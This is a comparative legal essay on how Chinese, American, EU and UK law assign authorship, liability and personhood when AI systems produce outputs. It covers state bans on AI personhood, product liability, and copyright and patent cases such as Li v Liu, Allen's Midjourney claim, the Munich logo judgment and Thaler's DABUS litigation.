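# Who acts when an AI system acts: how China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom assign authorship, liability and guilt

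## Persons, tools and the ways an AI system's act can be assigned

Attribution is the legal step that treats an event as the act of a particular person. Courts usually do this without comment, as when a driver turns the wheel and the turn counts as the driver's act. Attribution becomes contentious when an artificial intelligence (AI) system chose the words, drew the picture or steered the car, because several people contributed to the event and none of them did quite the thing in dispute. Courts, legislators and regulators in China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have faced this problem in copyright, contract, injury claims, criminal trials and the rules for weapons. In all four jurisdictions, the software cannot be the one who acted, because in law it is not a person. The act must therefore belong to one or more of the people and companies involved with the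 software, or to nobody.

### Legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and be sued. Human beings have it from birth, and anything else has it only if lawmakers or judges have conferred it. The standard definition, from the jurist John Salmond in the early twentieth century, covers any being, human or not, that the law regards as capable of rights or duties. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the American law professor Liebman (2026) calls this the orthodox theory. It has few requirements, and US law already treats corporations, municipalities and ships as persons.

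Liebman also discusses the "bundle theory" of the legal scholar Visa Kurki, which treats legal personality as a cluster of separate capacities, such as making contracts, owning property, suing and answering for crimes. An infant can sue through a guardian but generally cannot commit a crime. American courts once punished enslaved people as criminals while treating them as property. If Kurki is right, a legislature could give software one capacity, such as holding money to pay damages, and withhold the rest.

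Neither theory would stop a legislature from making software a legal person, so the case against it has to be practical. The law professor Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, starts from why companies are persons. Personhood lets investors pool money and cap their losses, helps the economy grow, and gives anyone the company injures somebody to sue. An AI system has no assets of its own, so if its personhood shielded the developer, a victim could sue only the system and would collect nothing. Some scholars would require the system to carry insurance or a bond. Kalantry replies that nobody yet knows how large the harms could be, and that the company that built the system will always have more money to pay victims.

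A company also differs from an AI system in that it acts through people. When it signs a contract or commits a fraud, a court finds a director or employee whose signature or intention counts as the company's own. An AI system has no person within it whose state of mind a court could attribute to it.

### Five places to put the act

An invented case shows the choices. A developer trains a language model. A provider, often the same company, builds a shop assistant on the model and rents it out under its own brand. A hardware shop, the deployer, puts the assistant on its website. A customer, the user, asks how to clean a mouldy wall, and the assistant recommends mixing two products. The mixture gives off a poisonous gas that puts her neighbour in hospital. The assistant has also drawn a picture for the bottle's label at the customer's request.

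The poisoning may be the customer's act, if she coaxed the assistant into naming a dangerous mixture because she wanted the neighbour gone. It may be the shop's, because the shop offered the public advice that customers would take as its own. It may be the developer's, if its testers had seen the model recommend such mixtures and it released the model anyway. A legislature can also settle the question with a deeming rule, a statute that names someone as author or actor whether or not that person did the thing. Such a rule might treat whoever runs an advice service as giving every answer the service produces. The United Kingdom adopted a deeming rule for copyright in 1988, which makes the author of a computer-generated work the person who made the arrangements for it.

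The act may also be nobody's. The neighbour then bears her own loss. Nobody owns the copyright in the picture, so anyone may copy it, which does little harm. A legal system can therefore sensibly assign the act to nobody in the case of the label but refuse to do so in the case of the gas.

To choose among the people involved, lawyers distinguish between causing harm, intending it and failing to prevent it. The usual test is that a person causes harm if it would not have happened without something they did. Everyone in the chain meets this test, including the developer who trained the model and the customer who did the pouring, so causation alone leaves too many candidates. Far fewer people intend the harm, which means acting in order to bring it about. Many crimes also cover recklessness, where someone sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. A court cannot use the software's intention, so it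 has to find a person who intended the output or did not care what it would be. Failing to prevent harm is usually not a wrong unless the person had a duty to act. A passer-by who glances at the screen and says nothing will rarely have that duty, but a shop that read a complaint about the same advice a week earlier probably does. Developers' conduct tends to be a failure to prevent harm, because they seldom want any particular output and could often have blocked it.

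What the neighbour must prove depends on the kind of liability. Fault-based liability requires proof that the defendant was careless or meant the harm, for example that the shop ignored the complaint, while strict liability does not. Under a New Jersey bill of October 2026, A5607, chatbot providers could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, as Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill was still in committee in mid-November. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. English law is narrower. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), its strict liability for defective products applies to AI mainly where a manufacturer has built it into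 a physical object, and otherwise the injured person bears the loss unless someone was at fault.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. It does not fit AI systems, because it requires a second person who did wrong. If a member of staff carelessly loaded the wrong product list into the assistant, the shop is vicariously liable for that employee. The shop cannot be vicariously liable for the assistant's own mistake, so a court that wants to hold it liable needs another legal basis, such as treating the advice as the shop's own statement.

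### How each system leaves software out

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as civil subjects. The Hangzhou Internet Court relied on software's absence from this list when it held that a chatbot could not make a declaration of intent, a statement by which a person means to bind themselves legally. English law has no such list and no statute on the point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and practitioners, began its 2026 statement on AI harms from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

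The European Union came closest to treating AI systems as legal persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a long-term legal status for robots. Under it, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they caused. The Commission never proposed it. In a 2018 open letter, more than a hundred experts in law and robotics objected that the status would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, and in October 2020 Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain.

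In the United States, state legislatures have denied AI legal personhood by statute. Idaho was first, in 2022. *Personhood Status* (2023), in the Idaho Code, bars personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022. Utah followed in 2024. *Legal personhood restricted* (2026), in the Utah Code, prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI and weather.

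North Dakota's 2023 act does less than these two, though it is often listed with them. According to Liebman, the bill as introduced would have denied personhood even to corporations. Legislators cut it back, and *House Bill No. 1361*, as enacted, only excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Tennessee did the same in 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, its law became a public act on 28 April, after votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count "at least four states" that prohibit AI personhood, presumably by including the North Dakota and Tennessee definitions along with the two bans.

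Other attempts have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. Most sponsors of these measures have been Republicans, but a Kentucky Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill in September 2026, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

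The four enacted laws rule out assigning responsibility to software but leave open who should bear it instead. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* tries to settle that too. It would make the owner or user who directed or employed the AI system responsible for harm, even when someone has misused the system. Developers and manufacturers would be responsible only for defects or negligence. But the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who creates, controls or deploys a system, so a developer may also be an owner, and it is unclear which rule would then apply. The bill also defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office.

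Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, objects that such laws close the question too early. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, he points out that none of them has an expiry date, provides for scientific review or distinguishes present systems from future ones. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He would add a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, had already sued over Utah's statute. Its complaint, Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), alleges that the statute constrains the courts and every future legislature. Utah replied, in State of Utah (2025), that the plaintiffs lack standing and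 that the question is a political one.

Legislators answer that they are addressing a more immediate danger than machine consciousness. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told SAN, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that he wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". That is a reasonable reply as far as it goes, and Rost accepts that an expiry date would not weaken it. But both sides may overrate the statutes. Kalantry found no court that had granted AI personhood, so the laws change little in present disputes. A defendant can still blame the software by arguing that it acted autonomously, without calling it a person, and California has had to bar that defence separately. A later legislature can also repeal an ordinary statute. Rost's objection applies most strongly to Ohio's bill, whose drafters declare AI systems "nonsentient",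 a factual claim that future evidence could disprove. Idaho's law contains no such claim, and legal personality has never depended on consciousness, since companies have it.

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering nearly the opposite. A draft bill of June 2026, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" within a supervised trial. An AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would run the company's daily affairs. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the company could hold property, take on obligations and be sued in its own name. The backers argued in Fortune (2026) that this gives people seeking damages a defined party to sue. Jenkins (2026), who expects the bill to reach the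 legislature in 2027, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company from liability. Formally, the company would be the person, as with any other company, and the software only its manager. Hoel and Aguirre think this distinction would mean little in practice. For an injured outsider, much would depend on how much money the company has to hold, which is the question Kalantry raises.

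### Whose word counts

Rulings and statements on AI carry different weight. An ordinary Chinese judgment binds the parties and, formally, no other court. The Supreme People's Court keeps the system consistent by selecting, editing and ranking cases. *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, from Supreme People's Court Monitor, describes the ranks. Guiding cases are approved by the court's judicial committee. A former judge calls them "de facto binding", and courts facing similar facts should refer to them. Reference cases come next, in a database that opened in 2024 and held 5,216 of them by late December 2025. Typical cases signal policy to lower courts and educate the public. A local ruling outside these ranks is evidence of how some judges reason. Foreign readers often know such a ruling only from a court's summary or a press report, which may omit the facts that decided it.

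In the United States, contract and injury law belong mainly to the states and copyright to the federal government, so Idaho's statute does not affect who can be an author under federal law. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. An executive order cannot do that by itself, so President Trump's order of December 2025 instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funds. By 1 July 2026, states had still enacted 109 AI laws that year, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). A trial court's decision binds only the parties to the case, while an appeal court's also binds the courts beneath it.

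EU regulations such as the AI Act apply directly in every member state and prevail over national law, while directives take effect through national legislation. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret EU law, and national courts can send it questions. Most contract and injury law remains national, so a German judgment about a chatbot's promise does not bind French courts.

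In the United Kingdom, higher courts bind lower ones, but they have decided few cases about harm from AI, so lawyers rely on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on the subject. The Master of the Rolls, England's senior civil judge, oversaw the statement as chair, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*). A judge facing a first case on AI harm is therefore likely to read this one too.

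## Copyright in pictures made with prompts

Copyright lets the author of a picture stop other people from copying it. It covers the picture's expression, meaning its particular lines, colours and composition, but not the underlying idea, which anyone may use. Someone who types prompts into an image generator and claims copyright in the result therefore has to show that they made the expression themselves. If no human made it, nobody owns the copyright. Judges and officials in China, the United States, Germany and the Czech Republic have reached different results in such claims on similar facts.

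The arguments depend on how the generators work. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the programs in most of these disputes, start from random noise and remove it step by step until they produce a picture that fits the prompt. The prompt guides this process, but the starting noise and the patterns the model learned from its training pictures determine much of the rest, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different picture.

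### Li v Liu

On 24 February 2023 Li Yunkai used Stable Diffusion to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. Lin (2025) describes his steps in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*. Li added another person's fine-tuned model to the software and typed 20 terms for what he wanted. He also entered a negative prompt, a list of 120 terms for things to keep out of the picture, 119 of them copied from elsewhere. After seeing a first result, he kept adding to the main prompt and got the disputed picture after ten more terms. Two days after he began, he posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu with tags that marked it as AI work. Liu Yuanchun took it, cropped off Li's watermark and used it to illustrate a poem on another site.

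Li sued, and on 27 November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court found for him. Chinese copyright law protects original "intellectual achievements". The court sets out its reasoning in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its typical cases on AI. It held that the picture was an intellectual achievement because Li had made an "intellectual investment" between first imagining it and choosing the final version. The picture was original because he had expressed his own aesthetic judgement in selecting and arranging the prompts and settings and in making later adjustments. The court also had the software run during the proceedings, and changing individual prompts or settings produced different pictures.

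The court still had to decide who had made the picture. Chinese copyright law limits authorship to the same persons and organisations that the Civil Code recognises, which excluded the model. The court also ruled out the model's developer, because the developer had built the software without deciding anything about this picture. It contrasted the model with a commissioned painter, who has a will of her own and is the author of what she paints. Because the model has no will, the court treated it as a tool. According to *Li v Liu*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court attributed the creative input to the person who configured and directed the model. Liu had to publish an apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars. The court also told Li that good faith and the public's right to know required him to state which AI model he had used.

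The comparison with the painter supports a weaker conclusion than the one the court drew. If the model has no will, it is not the author, but it does not follow that Li made every choice visible in the picture, since some may have been made by no one. Lin points out that Chinese judges do not separate the user's contribution from the developer's, although the developer's design affects how a prompt becomes an image.

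The court followed an approach that Chinese judges had already taken to automatic cameras. In Gao v Youku, the claimants had sent up a balloon carrying a camera that filmed automatically on a preset program. The trial court refused copyright in frames from the film because the recording was automatic and did not show the claimants' personality. The appeal court reversed because the claimants had chosen the time, place and camera settings, had picked and edited the frames, and could have repeated the flight until they liked the result. In 2020 a senior judge of the Supreme People's Court cited this case at a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting to explain how China would treat AI output.

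Li v Liu is the best-known Chinese ruling on AI pictures, but it is a weak precedent. It comes from a trial court, and neither side appealed. Liu argued only that AI pictures have little market value, so nobody challenged Li's account of his own creativity.

### Claimants without records

Later Chinese claimants faced more resistance. In 2025 the People's Court of Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, rejected a claim by a designer surnamed Feng, who had used Midjourney to draw chairs shaped like butterflies and accused a manufacturer of copying them. She could not produce original records of the process or recreate the pictures, and the court did not accept that her prompts showed original choices.

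The Beijing Internet Court later rejected a claim by a content creator named Zhou, who had made a picture of a crystal cat pendant and shared it in a WeChat group. A company that had been Zhou's business partner used the picture for promotion in 2023 and 2024, and argued that both sides had worked on the prompts. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had kept no generation records and offered a reconstruction made during the lawsuit by feeding the finished picture into the software's describing function, which turns a picture into words. The court rejected the reconstruction because a description drawn from the finished image cannot show what anyone typed beforehand. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* adds that the court found the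 simulation inconsistent with the original process and not comparable to it. An appeal court upheld the decision.

One of the judges, Wang Yanjie, listed the evidence that would have helped: prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of what the creator selected and changed. Wang applied the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a right must prove it, but added that generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so a court must look case by case for an original contribution. In Li v Liu, the court had been more generous and accepted that Li created the picture independently because there was no contrary evidence. The court evidently sees the two rulings as compatible, because it announced the pendant decision on 16 September 2025, six days after issuing the collection that opens with Li v Liu. Both rulings apply the same legal test, but claimants now need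 records to meet it.

In November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai refused copyright protection for six sets of English prompts that the claimant had written for Midjourney in 2022. According to National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the prompts called for jellyfish, koi, mushrooms and other fantasy subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, drawn as if on papyrus in a biological encyclopedia. The court treated the prompts as lists of styles, subjects and materials, which are ideas and not expression. McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) dates the judgment to 6 November.

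This does not contradict Li v Liu, since someone may have no copyright in a list of instructions and still own the copyright in the result. But it makes Li's authorship harder to explain, because if his thirty terms were only ideas, it must rest on the adjustments and choices he made.

Neither the Supreme People's Court nor a provincial high court appears to have ruled in 2026 on a picture made with prompts. The closest indication of a higher court's view is a remark by Cao Jie, a vice president of the Shanghai High People's Court, who called clarity about the protection of prompts crucial to the AI industry in City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. The remark is not binding, and the Chinese position still rests on trial court rulings and one appeal.

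### Prompts as ideas in the United States

American disputes usually begin at the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers works. Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work must apply before suing over it. In January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The Office reasoned that prompts are instructions that "convey unprotectible ideas", and that the user does not control how the system processes them (quoted in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI*, 2025).

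Critics sometimes overlook the limits of this conclusion. The conclusion applies "given current generally available technology", so better tools could change it. People may also own what they add. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) lists creatively selecting or arranging AI material and substantially modifying it as ways to do this. A human drawing also stays protected if it remains visible in the output. By early 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, with each claim limited to the human part.

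Jason Allen is asking a court to reject this approach. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. By his account he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, and each entry returned four candidate images. He picked one, asked for variations on it and accepted one of those. He then enlarged the image with software and repaired flaws in Photoshop. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and in September 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado.

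The government gave its fullest answer in January 2026, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its lawyers argued that an author is the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression, and that Allen supplied only ideas, such as a genre, a tone and a historical style. They said the number of attempts could not change that, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that labour alone earns no copyright. They compared the user to a client who commissions a painting and sends back several versions, but does not become its painter. Beijing's judges had also discussed the commissioned artist, but to show that a model is different from a person.

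American law lets people be authors without doing the drawing. In Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce, a 1991 case about maps, an appeals court held that someone who directed a printing firm in specific detail could be the author, because the printers only transcribed what he had already worked out. For pictures made with prompts, the question is whether the generator merely transcribes what the user has worked out or composes the picture itself.

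The government relied on Midjourney's own instructions to users to show that Midjourney composes the pictures. The company advised short prompts, said that anything left out "will be randomized", and warned that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake. The government also produced twelve images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All showed a green owl-shaped jug, but the shape, shade and eyes varied. A longer prompt for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship produced a woman who was not elderly, in a generic science-fiction setting.

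The pictures are good evidence about Midjourney at the time but weaker evidence about Allen, because he never disclosed his prompts. He told the Office that doing so would be like "explaining a magic trick". Nobody could therefore compare his prompts with the image, and that should count against him, since he claimed to have determined what the image showed.

Allen's main reply is that the Office has a double standard. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a large part in the result, while the Office asks prompters for precise control. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes the case as fully briefed and likely to bring the first court decision on how much human direction is enough. A federal appeal court had already held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a machine cannot be an author, but it left this question open because the claimant listed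 no human author. Allen's case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

A win for the applicant might settle little, because the court is reviewing whether a federal agency acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, and the government argues that the most a judge could order is for the agency to reconsider the application.

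A suit filed in California in May 2026 may be a harder test for the Office. It concerns a photograph that Ankit Sahni took of a sunset over a building and had an AI tool redo in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration several times. Sahni's photograph and its composition are still perceptible in the result, and the Office said in 2025 that it would recognise this kind of human contribution. None of Allen's words clearly survive in his picture in that way. It is also hard to say what Sahni should disclaim. His choice of style does not help him much, since copyright does not protect ideas and a style is an idea.

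### The European standard

EU law protects a work if it is the "author's own intellectual creation". Legislators first used that phrase for software, photographs and databases, and the Court of Justice extended it to works generally in 2009. The court requires a work to reflect its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. A work is not original if technical needs, rules or other constraints left no room for choice. National courts apply this standard, and at least two have applied it to AI-generated pictures.

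In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague heard a claim against a law firm that had copied an image of hands signing a contract. The claimant had used OpenAI's DALL-E to generate the image for his website. His only evidence that it came from his prompt was his own word, and the court dismissed the case because he had not proved that he was the author. It added that an AI system cannot be an author and that a prompt of this kind gives only a picture's theme, which copyright does not protect. The court's remarks on prompts carry limited weight because the evidence was so thin.

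The Munich District Court's February judgment, *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), examines the question in much more depth. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* identifies it as the first German ruling on a prompter's claim to authorship. A man had generated three logos with AI, and an acquaintance put them on his own website without permission. The two had already been arguing about copyright in AI output, and the judge suspected that they were litigating partly out of scientific interest. The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who carves in stages and checks each one against the figure in his mind.

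The court accepted that prompting can make someone an author, even through successive prompts. But the creative elements in the prompts must "dominate the output" enough for the whole to count as the person's own creation, and the claimant has to prove this. Time, diligence and a paid subscription to the software are irrelevant.

None of the logos passed the test. The claimant's prompt for one, a laptop with a book floating in front of its screen, was two lines asking for something simple but unusual. He had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt for another, an envelope in front of a columned building, but much of it asked for qualities such as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original". Where it mentioned particular elements, it let the system choose among waves, rays, concentric circles and pulsating forms, and add any suitable colours to navy blue. The judge considered this no different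 from a written order to a human designer.

A logo of a handshake and a bell came closest to protection. The claimant chose one of four proposals and revised it over several rounds. He specified different skin colours for the two hands and a suit sleeve on one of them, and he asked for finer hands and for one to look more feminine. The court regarded these mostly as corrections, or as minor influence on a design that the system had already produced. That view is open to dispute, because the two skin colours and the sleeve were specific choices, made with the stated purpose of representing diversity, and they are visible in the final image. A judge willing to protect small contributions might have protected those features. However, the claim covered the whole logo, and the court assessed it as a whole.

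The decision comes from the lowest tier of the German civil courts, though its reasoning rests on Court of Justice rulings. In the United Kingdom, the rule on who counts as the author of a computer-generated work complicates the same question.

### Randomness and the photographer

The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office's lawyers both ran experiments to find out who controlled the picture. The court changed Li's prompts and settings and saw the picture change, which suggests that his input influenced the output. The lawyers kept the prompt constant and showed that the pictures still varied, which means that the words did not determine the output. Both findings can be true of the same software. But the Beijing result is evidence of Li's influence only if the starting noise stayed the same from run to run, because otherwise the picture would have changed anyway.

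Influencing a picture is not enough to make someone its author, since a client also influences a painter, but requiring complete control would be too strict, since no watercolourist decides exactly where the paint will run. Randomness therefore cannot defeat authorship by itself. The American government's lawyers agree, and in their brief they treat it only as evidence of how much expression came from Midjourney. Stable Diffusion's users can fix the starting noise, and the same words and settings will then return the same picture. This makes the process repeatable, but it does not mean that the user foresaw or chose the result.

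Allen relies on a 1951 remark by an American appeal court that an engraver whose hand jerks at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental mark as his own. The government answers that the engraver made the mark, whereas Allen wants to adopt marks that something else made. This seems right as far as it goes, because the thunderclap alters one detail of a plate that the engraver otherwise controls, while the generator makes the whole picture. Allen conceded that someone who picks up a shell on the beach may not gain rights in it.

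The photographer is a harder comparison. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen the costume and accessories, and arranged the light. European case law looks at similar choices of pose, background, framing and lighting. A photographer makes these choices about an existing scene, usually while looking at it, and the camera records the scene mechanically. In *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, Zhang Jinping (2025) objects that the Chinese courts treat a generator like a camera, even though a camera fixes what its user has visualised and a generator transforms it.

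Zhang would still protect some generated pictures. He proposes that the author must have visualised the work, had enough reasonable control for that original conception to be an effective cause of the final expression, and kept a record of the process. He also warns that authorship based on conception would carry liability. If the user who conceives a picture is its maker, the user is also the one who copies when the picture infringes. In 2024, however, a Guangzhou court held the provider liable over pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

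The balloon camera shows that the contrast is one of degree. Its owners, like Allen, saw their pictures only afterwards, and their authorship depended largely on choosing the conditions and then the frames. But American courts do not give a photographer rights in everything in the frame. In Harney v. Sony Pictures, decided in 2013, the photographer of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders had no rights in their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. If courts treated prompters the same way, they would protect only the features that the person specifically chose. This answers much of Allen's complaint about a double standard, because the Office offered him limited protection.

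A picture made purely from prompts may contain little that copyright can protect. Li's choice of a young woman at dusk is an idea, and the particular face, hair and folds of cloth came from the model. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, argue that the machine makes the causal link between a person's creative act and the result less direct, and that even an elaborate prompt may not lead reliably to one result. Lin would find authorship in the refinement of the model's first output, and would then require very little originality of the picture.

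Newer tools favour that approach. The government conceded in a footnote that models released from early 2025 let users edit an image step by step in plain English, and that Allen's case does not concern them. With his tool he could only accept or reject each whole picture, and nothing suggested that his first 623 prompts affected the 624th. Someone who moves a figure, relights a room and redraws a hand over fifty rounds has a much better claim. However, step-by-step editing failed in the Munich handshake case because the instructions stayed general.

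### How far China and the United States agree

Officials and judges in China and the United States now expect claimants to identify particular human choices, and the burden of proof is on the claimant. Effort alone is not enough in either country, although the phrase "intellectual investment" in China's test might suggest that it is. The appeal court in the balloon case required more than labour, but less than the personal stamp that the trial court had asked for. Missing or withheld records have also hurt claimants in both countries. Zhou lost for lack of a log, and Allen weakened his case by withholding his.

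Chinese courts and the US Copyright Office disagree about what a record of prompts, settings and revisions can prove. In China, it may persuade a court that the user is the author of the entire image. The Copyright Office uses it to separate the human's part from the machine's, and counts prompts toward the machine's part however many there are. A Chinese claimant with a good record may therefore win rights that an American applicant could get only by editing the picture.

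If Li had applied to register his picture in Washington, he would probably have failed, because he did not change it after the model produced it. Allen might have done better in Beijing, because he could show hundreds of revisions and some editing in Photoshop, but he would have had to hand over his prompts.

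## Works and inventions said to have no human author

Li Yunkai and Jason Allen each wanted the law to treat a generated picture as their own work. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, instead told copyright and patent offices that his software had produced a picture and two inventions with no human creator, and that the rights were his because he owned the software. Most offices and judges accepted this account for the sake of argument, so their rulings cover who can be an author or inventor but are not evidence that his software worked alone.

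### A machine on the application form

In May 2019 Thaler applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Millett (2025), in her judgment on his later appeal, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, recounts that he listed his software, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused to register the picture because no human being had created it.

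Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but challenged the requirement. He also invoked the rule on works made for hire, which makes an employer the author of what employees create in their jobs. The Office's Review Board answered that he had no contract with the machine. When he then sued, he told the trial court for the first time that he had instructed and directed the software. In 2023 the judge refused to consider this argument, because Thaler had based his whole application on the contrary claim.

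The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, ruled against him in March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett inferred the meaning from its other provisions. Authors own their copyright from the moment of creation, so they must be able to own property. Protection lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow and children can inherit some of the rights. Transferring a copyright requires a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Software has no lifespan, family, signature or intentions, and wherever the act mentions machines it treats them as tools. The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the act.

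Millett conceded that none of these features is essential. Childless people are authors, and married women in nineteenth-century America were authors even when the law barred them from owning copyrights. Her argument depends on the act as a whole, and it is persuasive because, if machines could be authors, the statute's rules about an author's widow would have to cover machines too.

The best reply is that a company cannot leave a widow either, yet American law can treat it as the author of its employees' work. Millett answered that the act only says an employer is "considered the author", and that a human being must still have created the work. The United States therefore also has a rule that treats someone other than the creator as the author, but it only moves authorship from one person to another and does not apply when no human created the work.

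On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the government had urged. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the law. The Court gave no reasons, and a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling.

Several questions remain open. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, so it did not rule out Congress changing the law. It also did not decide whether building and using the machine could make Thaler the author, because he had given up that argument. Allen's case concerns how much human direction makes someone an author. Millett wrote that an author could be the person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", but did not choose among these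 developers, deployers and users. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* infers that the rule will have little practical effect, because an applicant need only name a person. That may be true of the judgment, but the Copyright Office still refuses protection for the parts of a work that a machine made.

### The same claim in patent law

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. The applicant must usually name the inventor, and an applicant who is not the inventor must explain how they got the right to the patent. In 2018 Thaler filed two applications in the United Kingdom. The High Court described the inventions in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* as a new kind of food or drink container and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. Thaler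 said the inventor was DABUS, an AI system he had developed.

Thaler's AI system, DABUS, had no rights to sell or give him, so he relied on accession, the doctrine by which the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents his side of the litigation, also argues that taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to human inventors who did their own, though it does the machine no wrong. Thaler eventually filed patent applications in 18 jurisdictions.

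In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Federal Circuit rejected the claim that an AI system can be an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this means a natural person. They cited a Supreme Court ruling on the same word in another statute, and the Patent Act's use of "himself" and "herself". Their argument is simpler than Millett's because Congress had defined "inventor". They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with help from AI.

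The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, without explicitly requiring a human. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the deviser must be a natural person. Under section 7 of the act, only the inventor or someone who claims through the inventor may receive a patent, and nothing in section 13, on naming the inventor, suggests that a machine could be one. The court also rejected the argument that a machine's owner acquires the inventions it generates by accession, because an invention is not tangible property.

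The Artificial Inventor Project points out that people also own the bitcoin their computers mine, even though bitcoin is intangible. But that example does not address the court's other reason, which was that accession could give Thaler the invention only if DABUS was an inventor, and under the act it was not. Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, stressed that the appeal did not concern whether machine-made advances should be patentable or whether the meaning of "inventor" should be wider (NIPC Law, *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS*, 2023).

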